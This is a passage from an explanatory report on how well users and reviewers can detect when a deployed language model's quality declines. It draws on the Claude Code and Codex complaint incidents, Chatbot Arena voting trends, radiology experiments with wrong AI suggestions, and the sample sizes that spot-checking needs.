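A second series of complaints began in March 2026. The causes, which the company explained that April in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, were three changes to the software around the model:

| Dates | Change | What users noticed | Why internal checks didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code reasoned less by default | It seemed less intelligent | Tests had shown a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
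| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of Anthropic's own tests |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | Worse code | The first evaluations showed no loss, but a broader set later included one with a 3% drop |

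The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of the product. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause once it started looking. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code than customers were, and Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the public version.

Some users who noticed a decline also tried to diagnose it. One, quoted by InfoQ (2026), blamed instructions to be "short and concise" for answers that the model had not checked against its source material. The user had presumably compared the answers with the source, because an unchecked answer can still read well.

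These incidents suggest that people can tell when a model gets worse, but they don't show that any one person can. If a fault garbles one answer in 10,000, someone who reads 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing a garbled one. If 100,000 people each read that many, about 1,000 will see one, and some will complain. The operator then has to recognize those complaints among all the others, which was difficult in both incidents.

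Programmers are also unusually well placed to notice faults, because running a model's code can expose errors that they would miss by reading it. A person who asks for the date of a treaty gets no such test. The record is also biased, because the public learns only of faults that somebody noticed. A fault that only added a few wrong dates might never have been reported.

None of these incidents involved damage to the stored weights. They show how people react to a model that performs worse, but a pruned or quantized model may go wrong in ways that are harder to notice.

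### Complaints about models that have not changed

Users also complain when there is no major fault. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming assistant. The team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), describes no conclusive large problem that would explain a steady decline. It attributes the complaints to several smaller faults and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some linked to new features such as compaction, which condenses a long conversation.

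People's standards can also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so new versions could not explain any change in the verdicts. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share who said both were bad averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

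Their explanation separates the quality of the two answers, q_a and q_b, from the voter's standard, r. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

If the answers have qualities of 6 and 5 and the standard is 5.5, the voter picks the first. If the standard rises to 6.5, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better. This fits the votes from 2024, when rejections kept rising but voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often as before.

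The trend also appeared among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, but they didn't have the prompts themselves, so they couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. They also couldn't tell from the data whether voters demanded more or noticed more flaws.

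Whatever the cause, 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes would have seemed to be getting worse. Subtracting the trend in votes on the other unchanged models reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. An operator could make the same correction by keeping a few unchanged models in its user ratings.

Rising standards are a poor explanation for a sudden burst of complaints, because at 1.71 points a month the share of rejections would rise by only about 0.4 points in a week. A slow decline is much harder to interpret. To investigate one, an operator should have people compare new answers with saved answers from the intact model, without telling them which is which.

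### When people accept wrong advice

In everyday use, a person usually has one answer and must decide whether to believe it. The best evidence on how people decide comes from medicine. It is indirect, because the researchers deliberately supplied wrong advice instead of damaging a model.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

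The difference between the two figures in each pair shows how a system's errors lead to errors by the people using it. If the radiologists reacted as they did in the experiment, then for every 100 suggestions that went from right to wrong, the inexperienced ones would make about 60 more mistakes and the very experienced ones about 37 more. The difference doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have done alone, because the higher figure in each pair is for cases with correct advice.

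Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals in which incorrect advice lowered accuracy compared with no advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased responses greatly reduced the benefit.

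The mammogram result probably applies best to short answers from damaged models. A suggested grade, like a product category, has no grammar that could reveal an error. The radiologists even had the mammograms to check the grades against, while someone asking about an obscure fact often has no way to check the answer.

The experiment's numbers don't apply directly to degraded models, because 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than one would expect after mild compression, and damage may produce errors that are more or less plausible than the ones the researchers chose. The experiment also measured whether people rejected individual errors, not whether they realized that the system had become less reliable, and a radiologist could follow most of the wrong suggestions but still be suspicious of the system by the end of the session.

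The experiment also does not show that fluent writing makes people more trusting, because the suggestions were grades rather than written text. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this effect as a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

### How many answers a reviewer has to check

An organization could instead have someone regularly check a sample of the model's answers against the truth. Suppose 5% of the answers are normally wrong and damage raises this to 10%. If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

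n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 185 answers. The reviewer would expect about 9 errors at the old rate and 18 or 19 at the new one. At five minutes per answer, the check would take more than 15 hours. The formula also assumes that the organization already knows the old rate. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 435 answers from before the damage and 435 from after. Paired tests on the same questions can reduce the work, but they require the intact model's answers.

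The number depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches and how many requests the fault affects:

| Situation | Error rate the reviewer sees, before → after | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer catches every error | 5% → 10% | 185 |
| The reviewer catches half of the errors | 2.5% → 5% | 380 |
| The fault affects only 16% of requests | 5% → 5.8% | 6,100 |
| The reviewer only looks for incoherence, and every error is fluent | 0% → 0% | No number is enough |

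Even very experienced radiologists were right in fewer than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion, so assuming that people catch half of the errors is not pessimistic. The third row uses the share of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers in the worst hour of August 2025. A fault like that could end long before anyone had checked 6,100 answers.

Reading for incoherence is useless in the last row, but it becomes worthwhile if even a few of the new errors are garbled. Suppose one in ten is, so that damage garbles 0.5% of all answers. Suppose also that the intact model garbles only one answer in 10,000. Someone who reads 320 answers from the damaged model has an 80% chance of seeing at least one garbled answer, and reading 320 answers may take less time than checking 185. If only one in a hundred of the new errors is garbled, the same chance requires reading about 3,200 answers.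 An intact model would have about a one-in-four chance of garbling at least one answer in 3,200, so a single garbled answer would no longer be good evidence of damage.
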